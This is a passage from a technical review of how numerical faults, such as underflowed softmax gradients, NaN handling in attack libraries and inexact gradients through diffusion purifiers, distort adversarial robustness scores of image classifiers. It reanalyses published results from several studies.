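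At smaller budgets, though, the zero gradients had little effect on this model's score. Mahmood and colleagues consider changes of up to 8/255 unnoticeable on screen, and in that range both losses give 1.000, even though the cross-entropy attack tested nothing. By contrast, the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C had a zero gradient at the first step on only 179 of its 1,000 images, yet its score at 8/255 was .304 when it should have been 0. The share of zero gradients is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error, because leaving an image untested doesn't change the score if the image would have survived a proper attack anyway.

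SimpleCNN shows both situations at different budgets. At 16/255, both losses give .500. All the non-marks have changed label and the marks have kept theirs, but cross-entropy could hardly test the marks because 498 of the 500 started with a zero gradient. At 32/255, the attack with the logit difference changes the marks' labels too, while cross-entropy stays at .498, almost exactly the share of images with a zero first gradient.

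VGG-16's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack falls to 0 at 64/255 and then climbs to .453 at 255/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255. The attack therefore failed on the images that VGG-16 still classified correctly at 255/255, but VGG-16 was not among the three models whose zero gradients were counted, so nobody has shown that vanished gradients were the reason.

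Two other results remain unexplained. For the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, plain PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at .166 at every budget, which is close to the 179 in 1,000 images with zero gradients. Under APGD, accuracy started at .168 but rose to .647, and zero gradients at the starting images can't account for the difference.

The other puzzle is that the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) worked on the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, even though the PGD test had found a zero gradient on all 1,000 images. A single step can't change an image if the gradient there is zero. Yet FGSM with cross-entropy left an accuracy of .924 at 32/255, .500 at 64/255 and 0 at 255/255, almost the same as APGD with the logit difference. Perhaps the FGSM runs used a random start, a different batch size or a different way of computing the loss. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that the zeros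 depend on the attack's setup as well as on the model.

The fault did not affect every undefended model. Cross-entropy and the logit difference gave the same robust accuracy for the SVM at every budget, and for CaiT they differed by at most .002. For Twins trained on Gray-C, robust accuracy at 4/255 was .243 with cross-entropy and .011 with the logit difference, but it was 0 with both at 8/255.

### Earlier evidence from ordinary image classifiers

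Mahmood and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to observe zero gradients in classifiers without defensive mechanisms. As a general claim, this is wrong. About five years earlier, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) described attacks that fail because the loss is zero or nearly zero, and stressed that the problem is not confined to defended models.

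They looked most closely at a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation (weight decay or a similar penalty). They attacked it with FGSM at 8/255 and compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed.

| Average over images | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| ℓ2 size of the input gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |
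| Logit margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |

A small gradient alone doesn't prove a numerical fault, since a model that really is robust around an image may also have a flat loss there. But the average margin of the failures, 18.73, is above the float32 threshold of 16.6.

Lee and Chandrakasan also showed that many of the surviving images were not robust. FGSM left 14.04% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 3.08% when they aimed the loss at the second most likely class instead of the true one, and to 3.51% when they divided the logits by 10. Even adversarial examples made on a separate network trained with weight decay were slightly more effective than the direct attack, leaving 13.22%. For one image with a loss of exactly zero, following the model's own gradient out to 16/255 did not raise the loss, but following the other network's gradient raised it easily.

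The error was much smaller with PGD. On this network, PGD at 8/255 already left only 0.24% accuracy, so there was almost nothing to correct. One reason may be that PGD starts from a random point and computes a new gradient at every step. Once an image moves to a point where the network is less confident, the gradient becomes useful again.

The problem was worse on other ordinary models. At 4/255, the accuracy of a similar network with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations during training, was 6.26% under PGD but fell to 0.10% after the correction. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the test overstated the robust accuracy of a network four times as wide as the first by 19.62 percentage points. On the first network at 4/255, weight decay cut the overstatement from 8.71 to 4.48 points under FGSM and from 0.87 to 0.19 under PGD.

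Errors of this size can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about what makes a model robust. Several studies had suggested that wider networks resist attacks better. Lee and Chandrakasan's widest network beat one a sixteenth as wide by 10.14 points under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, but by only 0.41 points after they corrected for the near-zero loss and for abrupt changes of slope inside the network. When they removed weights from a large network trained without weight decay, its robust accuracy seemed to drop by more than 25 points, but with corrected attacks it dropped by less than one point. They attribute most of the discrepancy to the near-zero loss, which had inflated the original network's score more than those of the pruned networks.

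Lee and Chandrakasan looked for losses below 10⁻⁸ but did not count gradients that were exactly zero. In the ballot study, Mahmood and colleagues counted them for each image. They found an ordinary model on which a standard many-step attack failed for every image, even with no limit on how much it could change the image.

### Training for privacy, and rounding inside the network

Before the ballot study, Boenisch and colleagues examined another case, differentially private training. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, varying the amount of noise and the clipping bound, which limits how much any single example can influence an update. They then attacked each resulting model with PGD.

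In one of the two architectures, high noise combined with a high clipping bound made the attack's success rate stop rising after about ten steps. The rate never reached 100%, even with a large budget of 0.3. Tursynbek and colleagues had seen the same plateau in earlier work and concluded that private training could also improve robustness.

Boenisch and colleagues then tried the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients. Within an ℓ2 distance of 1, it fooled the two stalled models on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, compared with 19.1% for the same architecture trained normally. The models that had looked robust to PGD were among the easiest to fool. The other architecture showed no plateau at the same settings, so private training doesn't always mask gradients.

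Boenisch and colleagues have weaker evidence on the cause. Their privately trained models had more zero gradients than the normal ones, and the remaining gradients were much larger, ranging from about −200 to 200 at one layer of the affected architecture instead of −10 to 10. But they measured these gradients at layers inside the network, and many zeros there do not make the input gradient zero, because ordinary activation functions such as ReLU also produce zeros by switching units off. They mention numerical instability only as a possibility, and they don't report the logit margins that would help to test it. They also trained three more models with settings chosen to provoke masking, which shows that someone could cause it on purpose but not how often it happens by accident.

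Compressing a network can also remove its gradient. Quantisation saves memory by storing a network's numbers at a few fixed levels, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how heavily quantised models can appear resistant to gradient attacks for this reason. The cause differs from underflow because a rounding function is flat between its jumps. Its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, so computing it in double precision would also give zero.

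## Where do NaN and infinite values come from, and what does an attack do with them?

Besides the zero or slightly wrong gradients described so far, an attack's arithmetic can produce infinity or NaN, often because a probability, a gradient or a perturbation is exactly zero. A zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, but a NaN can enter the image, and the attack may then appear to have succeeded.

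### Logarithms of zero

A targeted attack lowers the loss $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the chosen wrong class. Suppose a two-class model has a logit of 0 for the true class and −200 for the target. In single precision $p_t$ underflows to 0, its logarithm is −∞ and the loss is +∞. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_j$. Backpropagation through the softmax then computes

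$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j g_j\,p_j\Big).$$

The sum contains $g_t p_t$, which is $(-1/p_t) \times p_t = -1$ in exact arithmetic but −∞ times 0, or NaN, with the stored values. Every logit's derivative includes this sum, so a single underflowed probability turns the whole input gradient into NaN.

An untargeted attack has the same problem when the true class's probability underflows. By then the model has already misclassified the image by a wide margin, so the NaN appears after the attack has succeeded.

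The usual remedy is log-softmax, which never stores the probability. With $m$ as the largest logit, it computes

$$\log p_t = z_t - m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m}.$$

In the example, log-softmax gives −200, so the loss is 200 and the derivatives are 1 and −1. A common shortcut is to keep the stored probability and take the logarithm of $p_t + 10^{-10}$ instead. The loss is then about 23, which looks normal, but backpropagation multiplies by $p_t = 0$, so the gradient is zero. This zero is harder to notice than the NaN it replaces. Log-softmax does not fix an untargeted attack on a confident, correct prediction, because the wrong classes' probabilities still underflow.

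The zero can also come from the image's pixels. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks, includes a Wasserstein attack, which measures a change to an image by how far brightness has to move across it. According to the changelog reproduced by Safety, a company that scans Python packages, ART 1.5.1 replaced pixel values of 0 with 10⁻¹⁰ before taking a logarithm and switched the calculation to double precision.

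### Divisions by zero

The normalised step divides the gradient by its norm, which gives 0/0 when the gradient is zero. Real attack code has had this fault. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests* lists a proposed change titled "Avoid NaNs when gradient is zero in JPEG and PGD attacks".

The norm of the perturbation δ can also produce NaN in attacks that look for the smallest change that works. These attacks add the norm to the loss, and some start from δ = 0. The derivative of the ℓ2 norm with respect to one pixel's change is $\delta_i / \lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which is again 0/0 at the start. Automatic differentiation multiplies the infinite slope of the square root at zero by the zero slope of $\delta_i^2$, so the first gradient is NaN regardless of the classifier. Using the squared norm avoids this, since its derivative is $2\delta_i$.

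Some programmers instead define a special square root whose slope at zero is 0. This is sensible for a distance, because a perturbation of zero is the smallest possible, but it can be wrong elsewhere. In Lightrun's *google jax nan when using npwhere and grad*, a maintainer of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, points out that squaring such a root gives a computed slope of 0 at zero. The slope should be 1, because the square of the root of x is x itself on the non-negative numbers.

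The DLR loss divides a difference of logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest are equal and the true class is among them, the result is 0/0. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, avoids this by adding 10⁻¹² to the denominator, which is lost to rounding when the gap is an ordinary size, such as 1 or 10. When the gap is zero, the loss becomes 0 and the gradient is about 10¹² times that of the logit difference. This doesn't disrupt the sign step, which uses only the sign of each gradient component.

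### Infinite values

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by a change of variable. It writes each pixel as $x = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value. To start, the code has to find the $w$ of the original image by taking the inverse tanh of $2x - 1$. Torchattacks first limits $2x - 1$ to the range from −1 to 1 and then computes

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1 + (2x-1)}{1 - (2x-1)}.$$

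$w$ is +∞ for a pixel of exactly 1, which gives 2/0, and −∞ for a pixel of exactly 0, which gives the logarithm of 0. According to the PyTorch 2.12 documentation, *torch.atanh* also returns +∞ for an input of 1 and −∞ for −1, and it returns NaN for inputs outside [−1, 1].

An infinite $w$ does not necessarily produce a NaN. The tanh of infinity is 1, so the pixel keeps its original value, and the slope there is 0. Adding a finite step to an infinite $w$ leaves it infinite, so the pixel stays fixed for the rest of the attack. On MNIST most of the background is exactly 0, so most of the image would stay fixed, and the attack could change only the strokes of the digit and their blurred edges.

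Other implementations multiply $2x - 1$ by 1 − 10⁻⁶ before the inversion, so $w$ is about 7.3 for a white pixel. The attack can then change the pixel, although at first the pixel changes by only about a millionth of any change in $w$.

Infinity is more dangerous when the code subtracts it from itself. Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest logit from every logit. If the largest logit has already overflowed to infinity, which happens most easily in 16-bit formats and in very long computations, this gives ∞ − ∞ for that class, which is NaN. The sum of the exponentials is then NaN too, and so is every probability.

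### The side of a condition that the code did not use

Programmers often protect a division with a condition that uses the quotient where the denominator is large enough and something else otherwise. Array libraries usually compute both sides for every entry and then pick one, so the output is correct but the gradient may be wrong.

*Unexpected NaN gradient propagated when applying boolean conditions*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, includes a small example, run in version 1.10.2, that returns s divided by t where t is above 10⁻⁶ and s otherwise. With s at 0 and t values of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the gradients with respect to s are 2, 2, NaN and NaN. The last two should be 1, since the condition selects s there. A reply in another thread, *Gradients of torch.where*, shows the intermediate gradients for a similar case. The unused side correctly receives a gradient of 0, but multiplying that 0 by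 the division's undefined slope gives NaN, and the sum is still NaN after the other side's 1 is added.

JAX has the same behaviour. Its *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that a NaN on either side of the "where" function reaches the gradient regardless of the condition. JAX's developers tried to fix this with a special multiplication in which 0 times anything is 0, but they found its consequences even worse, according to the discussion copied in Lightrun's *google jax gradients through npwhere when one of branches is nan*.

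Changing the denominator before dividing fixes the problem. If the code first replaces every unsafe t with 1, the unused quotient is finite and its contribution is zero. A finite value is also enough in the forum example, where replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁷ gives gradients of 2, 2, 1 and 1.

This fault is hard to spot in a robustness test because the model's predictions are normal. For example, a defence might divide each image by its contrast and use a condition to leave uniform images unchanged. A uniformly black image then gets a normal label and counts towards ordinary accuracy, but its input gradient is NaN.

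### One NaN through a step of PGD

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.6, the step size is 0.01, and every entry in the gradient is NaN. PGD first takes the sign of the gradient, and the rest of the update depends on the result. The NumPy 2.1 documentation gives the sign of NaN as NaN, while the 2017 documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.sign* gives zero. PyTorch is the most common framework for attacks, but its version 2.2 documentation for *torch.sign* does not mention NaN, so users have to test it on their installed version.

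| Operation | If the sign of NaN is NaN | If the sign of NaN is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the step to the pixel | NaN | 0.6 |
| Project into the budget, clip to 0–1 | NaN | 0.6 |
| Compute the new logits | all NaN | the same as before |
| Is the loss higher than the best so far? | no | no |
| Take the class with the largest logit | arbitrary | the true class |
| Count the image as | usually broken | robust |

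The middle rows of the table assume that projection and clipping, which take maxima and minima, return NaN when given NaN. Libraries have not always handled this case the same way. In *ReLU turns nan into zeros*, a user of an early PyTorch version found that ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and 0, turned NaN into 0. A later reply shows ReLU returning NaN in a release labelled 4.1 (presumably 0.4.1). Under the older behaviour, ReLU could set the affected units to 0, and a network given an image full of NaN could return ordinary logits.

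The comparison in the fourth row gives "no" because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. An attack that keeps only the point with the highest loss will therefore never replace its best point with one whose loss is NaN. But if the very first loss is NaN, no later loss counts as greater, so the attack can never record an improvement.

In the normalised step, one NaN in the gradient makes the norm NaN, and dividing by the norm then spreads the NaN to every pixel. The small constant in the denominator doesn't help, because NaN plus 10⁻¹² is NaN. An infinite entry is harmless under the sign step, which turns it into +1 or −1. In the normalised step it makes the norm infinite, so the finite entries become 0 and the infinite entry, divided by the infinite norm, becomes NaN. A NaN check that runs before the normalisation would miss this new NaN.

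### Replace, report, stop or pass on

According to the version 1.6.0 release notes from Trusted-AI, the project that maintains ART, the library's fast gradient and PGD attacks change NaN gradient values to 0.0 and log a warning. The reason given in the changelog is that a user should not lose a whole computationally intensive run to a NaN that appears late, and the attack should still return an adversarial example.

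Replacing a NaN gradient with zero is reasonable if the NaN appears late in the attack. If the true class's probability has underflowed because the attack worked, stopping in place keeps the success. But if the gradient is NaN from the first step, the image stays where it started and counts as robust. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for another attack library, shows an equivalent case in which PGD never updates the images because the gradient is zero, and the measured robust accuracy is 1.00.

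An attack also succeeds less often when gradients are zero for only part of the test set. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined heavily saturated networks, whose units sit on the flat parts of their activation functions. Its experiments crafted single-step attacks on versions of a network with different gains, which change how saturated it is, and tested the resulting images on the saturated original. Success closely followed the share of nonzero gradients. A simple stabilisation of the gradient computation let the standard attacks succeed. The comment could not establish that the same fault explained the originally published defence, because that defence's code was not available.

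ART handles NaN values in more than one way. According to Safety's copy of the changelog, version 1.5.3 moved part of a speech-recognition attack to double precision because its loss had become NaN, and made another implementation of the same attack stop early to avoid NaN gradients.

Torchattacks' version of APGD does not check for NaN, so it can pass NaN values on. It records the point with the highest loss, which a NaN can never enter, and separately records the latest point whose predicted label differs from the true one. The attack returns the second record. If an image turns into NaN, its predicted label is arbitrary, and if that label happens to be wrong, the attack stores that image as its adversarial example.

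AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built around APGD, tests success the same way. When its log is switched on, the second-to-last line includes the number of NaN values in the finished images, but this count does not affect the score. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that have survived so far, so a false success in the first attack removes the image from later attacks that might have tested it properly.

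The CleverHans library's single-step attack can stop with an error when its input contains a NaN, at least in the copy covered by IRT SystemX's coverage report for *fast_gradient_method.py*. An optional check, off by default, requires every input value to lie between the allowed minimum and maximum, and a NaN fails both comparisons.

Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents the old version 2.3.0, describes a sign attack that does nothing if the model has no gradient. The description doesn't specify how the attack handles NaN.

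These choices can change a score substantially. Suppose a ten-class model correctly classifies 1,000 images, 100 from each class, and the gradient is NaN from the first step for 200 of them, spread evenly over the classes. A library that replaces NaN with zero counts all 200 as robust. Another library lets the NaN into the image, and its search for the largest logit returns the first class whenever all the logits are NaN. It counts the 20 images in the first class as robust and the other 180 as broken. The two robust accuracies differ by 18 percentage points, though neither library has tested any of the 200 images.

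The second library's error is more unusual, since it makes the model look worse than it may be. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value only if every success is a real adversarial example, and an image made of NaN is not one. Checking each success against the budget should catch such an image, depending on how the comparison is written. Code that accepts an image if its distance from the original is at most ε will reject a NaN image, but code that rejects an image if its distance is greater than ε will let it through, because both comparisons are false when the distance is NaN.

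### Finding the operation that produced the NaN

A NaN may pass through a hundred layers before it shows up in the input gradient. PyTorch's anomaly detection, turned on with torch.autograd.set_detect_anomaly(True), checks the output of each operation during backpropagation and raises an error at the first NaN. If it was also on during the forward pass, the error message points to the line of code that created the failing operation. One run is then usually enough to tell a bad logarithm from a bad division. JAX has a similar setting, jax_debug_nans.

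The extra checks slow the computation, so they suit a handful of images better than a full evaluation. PyTorch's version detects only NaN, not infinities or zeros. It can also raise a false alarm by stopping at a NaN that later code would have discarded.

An error is also more useful than a silent NaN because an automatic indicator of unavailable gradients can detect it. Pintor and colleagues proposed such an indicator, meant to catch both non-differentiable components and numerical instability. For each image, they set it to 1 if the input gradient has zero norm or if computing the gradient returns an error. Taken literally, this definition misses a NaN that raises no error, because a NaN norm is not equal to zero. With anomaly detection switched on, the same NaN raises an error, so the indicator catches it.

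A simpler check is to count the non-finite entries directly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) did this for a ResNet-152 classifier on three datasets, with and without an added front end that had made models unusually hard to attack. During 50 steps of PGD on a sample of 500 images, no gradient was NaN or infinite. 99% of the absolute values were below 2,000, and only 10–30% were below 0.01. The front end made the extreme values more extreme by one or two orders of magnitude, but something other than NaN or infinite values caused the resistance to attack.

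## How do gradients vanish or explode inside long computations?

The zero gradients in confident classifiers arise at the softmax, the last step of the network. A gradient that has an ordinary size at the softmax can also become zero or infinite before it reaches the pixels, because backpropagation multiplies it by another set of slopes at every step. Some defences put thousands of layers between the image and the label.

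### A product of Jacobians

Suppose a model turns the image $x_0$ into $x_1$, then $x_2$, and so on up to $x_T$, from which it computes the loss $L$. The Jacobian $J_t$ of step $t$ is a table with the slope of each of the step's outputs with respect to each of its inputs. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{x_0} L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_T^\top \, \nabla_{x_T} L.$$

Backpropagation starts at the right-hand end and works towards the image. The table shows how the length of a gradient changes, starting from 1, if every multiplication scales it by the same factor, called the gain.

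| Gain per step | Length after 100 steps | Length after 1,000 steps | What float32 stores after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | infinity |

Real gains vary from step to step, and a shrinking stretch may offset a growing one. But once the running product has underflowed to zero, no later gain can restore it. How soon that happens also depends on the gradient's starting length. With a gain of 0.9, a gradient of length 1 reaches zero after about 990 steps. If the classifier is so confident that the gradient starts at 10⁻²⁰, it reaches zero after about 550.

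A sign attack can still use a gradient that is tiny but not zero. However, rounding can make the sign wrong when parts of the gradient differ hugely in scale. Suppose the gain per step is 1.1 in one direction and 0.9 in another. After 100 steps, both parts are ordinary finite numbers, but one is about 500 million times larger, and float32 keeps only about seven significant digits. If two large contributions to a pixel's gradient, 13,780 and −13,780, should cancel and leave the small part, 0.000027, rounding can easily leave an error of 0.001 instead. The sign step then moves the pixel in an arbitrary direction.

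A very large gradient can mislead an attack even in exact arithmetic. After 100 computation steps, each with a gain of 1.1, the slope predicts that changing the input by 0.01 will change the output by about 138, which is impossible if the output is an image with values from 0 to 1. The slope is correct only over distances much shorter than the attack's step.

### Purifiers and generative projections

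A purifier is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. PixelDefend, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, uses a generative model that predicts pixel values one after another. The defence searches near the incoming image for a version with a higher probability under that model. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline, partly because of the computation required and partly because the gradient would vanish as it was backpropagated through the purifier.

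Athalye and colleagues avoided the long product with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Write $g$ for the purifier and $f$ for the classifier. A purifier should return something close to its input, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the Jacobian of $g$ should resemble that of a function that changes nothing. BPDA runs the real purifier forwards and ignores it on the way back:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

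The approximation removes all the purifier's Jacobians from the gradient, leaving only the classifier's. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. It still cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. The forward pass has to use the real purifier, because when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely. They never computed the unrolled gradient, so their result shows that PixelDefend was weak but not whether that gradient would have vanished.

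BPDA did less well against Defense-GAN, which projects each MNIST digit onto the closest image that a generator $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues first searched over the generator's input $z$ instead of the pixels. A perfect projection would leave an image $G(z)$ unchanged, so the attack would not have to differentiate the projection. They found adversarial examples this way, but Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imperfect and changed these examples enough to make the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. It is unclear whether the rest are robust.

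Gradients can also explode without a long computation. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's units to zero and scales up the others. Athalye and colleagues found that its gradient exploded because the code divided by numbers very close to zero. They fixed this and averaged the gradient over ten random draws, and accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell to 0%. They didn't test the two changes separately in the results they report, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from fixing the division.

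### Diffusion-based purification

Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The purifier adds noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise in the same way, and passes the result to a classifier. DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and each step runs a large network. A related defence, GDMP, also steers the image towards the original input at every step.

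Ordinary backpropagation keeps every intermediate value, which needs too much memory here, so evaluators turned to substitutes:

- BPDA skips the purifier.
- The adjoint method treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation for the gradient, so its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate purifier removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, few enough to backpropagate through.
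- Checkpointing stores the image after each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. It takes longer but should give the exact gradient.

The choice greatly changed the results. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with figures from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). The number of attack steps and the test images differ between rows, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

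| Gradient used by the attack | Source of the figures | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 81.45% | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.38% | not given |
| Surrogate purifier | Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| DiffAttack, with extra losses | Kang and colleagues | 46.88% | not given |
| Checkpointing, by Liu and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues | 62.11% | not given |
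| Checkpointing, with corrected code | Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 19.53% |

Kang and colleagues reasoned that gradients could vanish or explode because hundreds of denoising iterations through a deep network add up to thousands of layers, and the gradient is a product across all of them. Their attack therefore adds a loss at intermediate steps, which pushes each partly denoised image away from its noisy counterpart. Gradients from these losses pass through fewer layers to reach the pixels than the gradient from the classifier's loss.

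The other rows cast doubt on this explanation. Lee and Kim got the same reduction without any extra loss. Their surrogate also shortened the product, so their result alone is consistent with either explanation. *ADBM* (2024), another re-evaluation of DiffPure, objects that the surrogate does not compute the full gradient. But Kassis and colleagues backpropagated through every denoising step and reached nearly the same figure with only ten attack steps, so the long product evidently carried a usable gradient.

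They also ran DiffAttack and a standard attack with the same corrected gradients, against a defence that purified each image several times and took a majority vote. On DiffPure, both attacks left 39.45% of images correctly classified. On GDMP, DiffAttack did slightly better, leaving 14.45% against 16.8%, a difference of about six images in 256. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it did worse, leaving 42.21% against 32.81% with one classifier. If the classifier's gradient had vanished during backpropagation, DiffAttack's extra losses at intermediate steps should have helped consistently.

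One reason to expect this is that a denoising step returns its input plus a small correction, so its gain is close to 1. Finer steps make each correction smaller. If each of 100 steps has a gain of 1.02, the total gain is about 7, and it is also about 7 for 1,000 finer steps with a gain of 1.002 each. Counting layers therefore exaggerates the danger, although gradients could still explode if the denoising network has very steep slopes.

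Kassis and colleagues also reject the vanishing-gradient account on theoretical grounds. Their theorem shows that an attack with accurate gradients steers the denoising network itself into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. This fits the poor results of BPDA, which discards the information needed for that steering. However, the theorem assumes a smooth purifier and does not limit how large or small the gradient can be. Measuring the gradient's length after each denoising step would test the account more directly.

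### Gradients that are finite but wrong

If the gradients did not vanish, something else must have made the earlier attacks weak. Lee and Kim give an example with SODEF, a defence that isn't based on diffusion but also involves a differential equation. They attacked it with AutoAttack both times and changed only how they computed the gradient. Robust accuracy was 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with direct backpropagation. The classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF, so the defence had reduced its robustness, although the adjoint result suggested an improvement.

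Kassis and colleagues found several checkpointing faults in published code, including one caused by rounding. A popular solver converts the starting time of the purification into a PyTorch tensor and subtracts small time steps from it. The checkpointing code repeats the subtraction with ordinary Python numbers, which round differently, so the backward pass calls the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. For one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient with and without this fault, using the same random noise. The relative error (the length of the difference divided by the length of the correct gradient) passed 90% once the purification covered 30 steps and reached about 100% at DiffPure's usual 100 steps.

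An error of 100% doesn't establish their conclusion that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. A gradient that pointed the right way but was far too short would also have an error near 100%, and the change in length would barely affect a sign attack. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would give an error of 141%. Attack results are better evidence, because the error alone can't distinguish a harmless change of length from a harmful change of direction.

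Guidance causes a different error. In GDMP, the input image is the starting point, and at every step the purifier also pulls the partly denoised image towards it. Existing code computed the gradient through the starting point but not through the pull. The pull is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation does not keep by default. On one image after 36 steps, the error was more than 100 times the length of the correct gradient, so the incomplete gradient must have been at least about 100 times as long as the correct one. An evaluator who saw only its length might diagnose an explosion, but it was too long because the code had left out a term that nearly cancels the rest.

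MimicDiffusion depends even more on that term because it builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% with the guidance gradients included, but they also changed the protocol, counting an image as robust only if none of 128 purifications led to an error. Under a majority vote over the purifications, which is harder for an attack to beat, they measured 25.78%. The change of protocol seems unlikely to account for most of a drop that large.

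A third fault appeared in the code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). *DiffHammer* had argued that DiffPure's apparent robustness came from averaging gradients over many random purifications and from testing the result only once. According to Kassis and colleagues, its code ran the purifier forwards in fine steps but went backwards in steps twice as long, using images stored from the fine run. The relative error at their settings was again about 100%. The next table compares the robust accuracy that Wang and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with what Kassis and colleagues measured using corrected gradients. An image counted as robust only if it survived ten purifications.

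| Purifier | Attack | Published | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffPure | standard | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.91% |
| GDMP | standard | 31.05% | 7.03% |

The standard rows compare PGD with AutoAttack, so their differences reflect both the change of attack and the gradient correction. In the other rows, the attack method stays the same and the values still fall by more than half. DiffHammer looks far better than the standard attack in the published column, but on GDMP the standard attack does better once both have correct gradients.

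The 62.11% figure in the earlier table has a similar history. Liu and colleagues also used checkpointing, but most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over 10 to 20 random purifications, while the corrected run averaged over 128, so less noise might explain part of the improvement. It is probably not the main reason, because when Kassis and colleagues repeated a stricter test by Liu and colleagues, averaging over only ten purifications, robust accuracy still fell by 25.39 points, to 30.86%.

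Some discrepancies are too small to matter much. The library that runs convolutions on the graphics card may use a different method when it recomputes a step, and this changed one gradient by 0.007%. A change that small would affect a sign attack only at pixels where the gradient is already close to zero.

### Saturated activations

A short network can lose its gradient too, if its slopes are small enough. The sigmoid activation, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$, which is at most 0.25 and nearly zero when the output is close to 0 or 1. At $u = 20$ the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but float32 rounds the output to exactly 1, so code that calculates the slope from the stored output gets zero.

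Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) used saturation as a defence in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, adding a training penalty that drives units into these flat regions. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge trained a three-layer sigmoid network on the same principle. More than 98% of its gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller. The whole gradient was zero for 97.9% of images.

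The single-step FGSM attack left this network with 96.6% accuracy. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy with a lower gain, the factor that multiplies $u$ before the sigmoid. At $u = 20$, halving the gain barely changes the output, which becomes 0.99995, but raises the slope to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which float32 can represent easily. Attack images made on the copy cut the original network's accuracy to 1.7%. In a version with ReLU units, where the final softmax had saturated instead, a similar rescaling cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

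That is strong evidence about their own network, but it doesn't explain everything in the original paper. Nayebi and Ganguli had also run 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, and mostly failed to fool the saturated network, although the image kept moving away from its starting point. A gradient of exactly zero would not have moved it. Rounding errors may have caused the movement, but Brendel and Bethge tested only the single-step attack. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) later said that reactivating the gradients was enough to defeat the defence, which is more than Brendel and Bethge claimed.

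### Spiking networks

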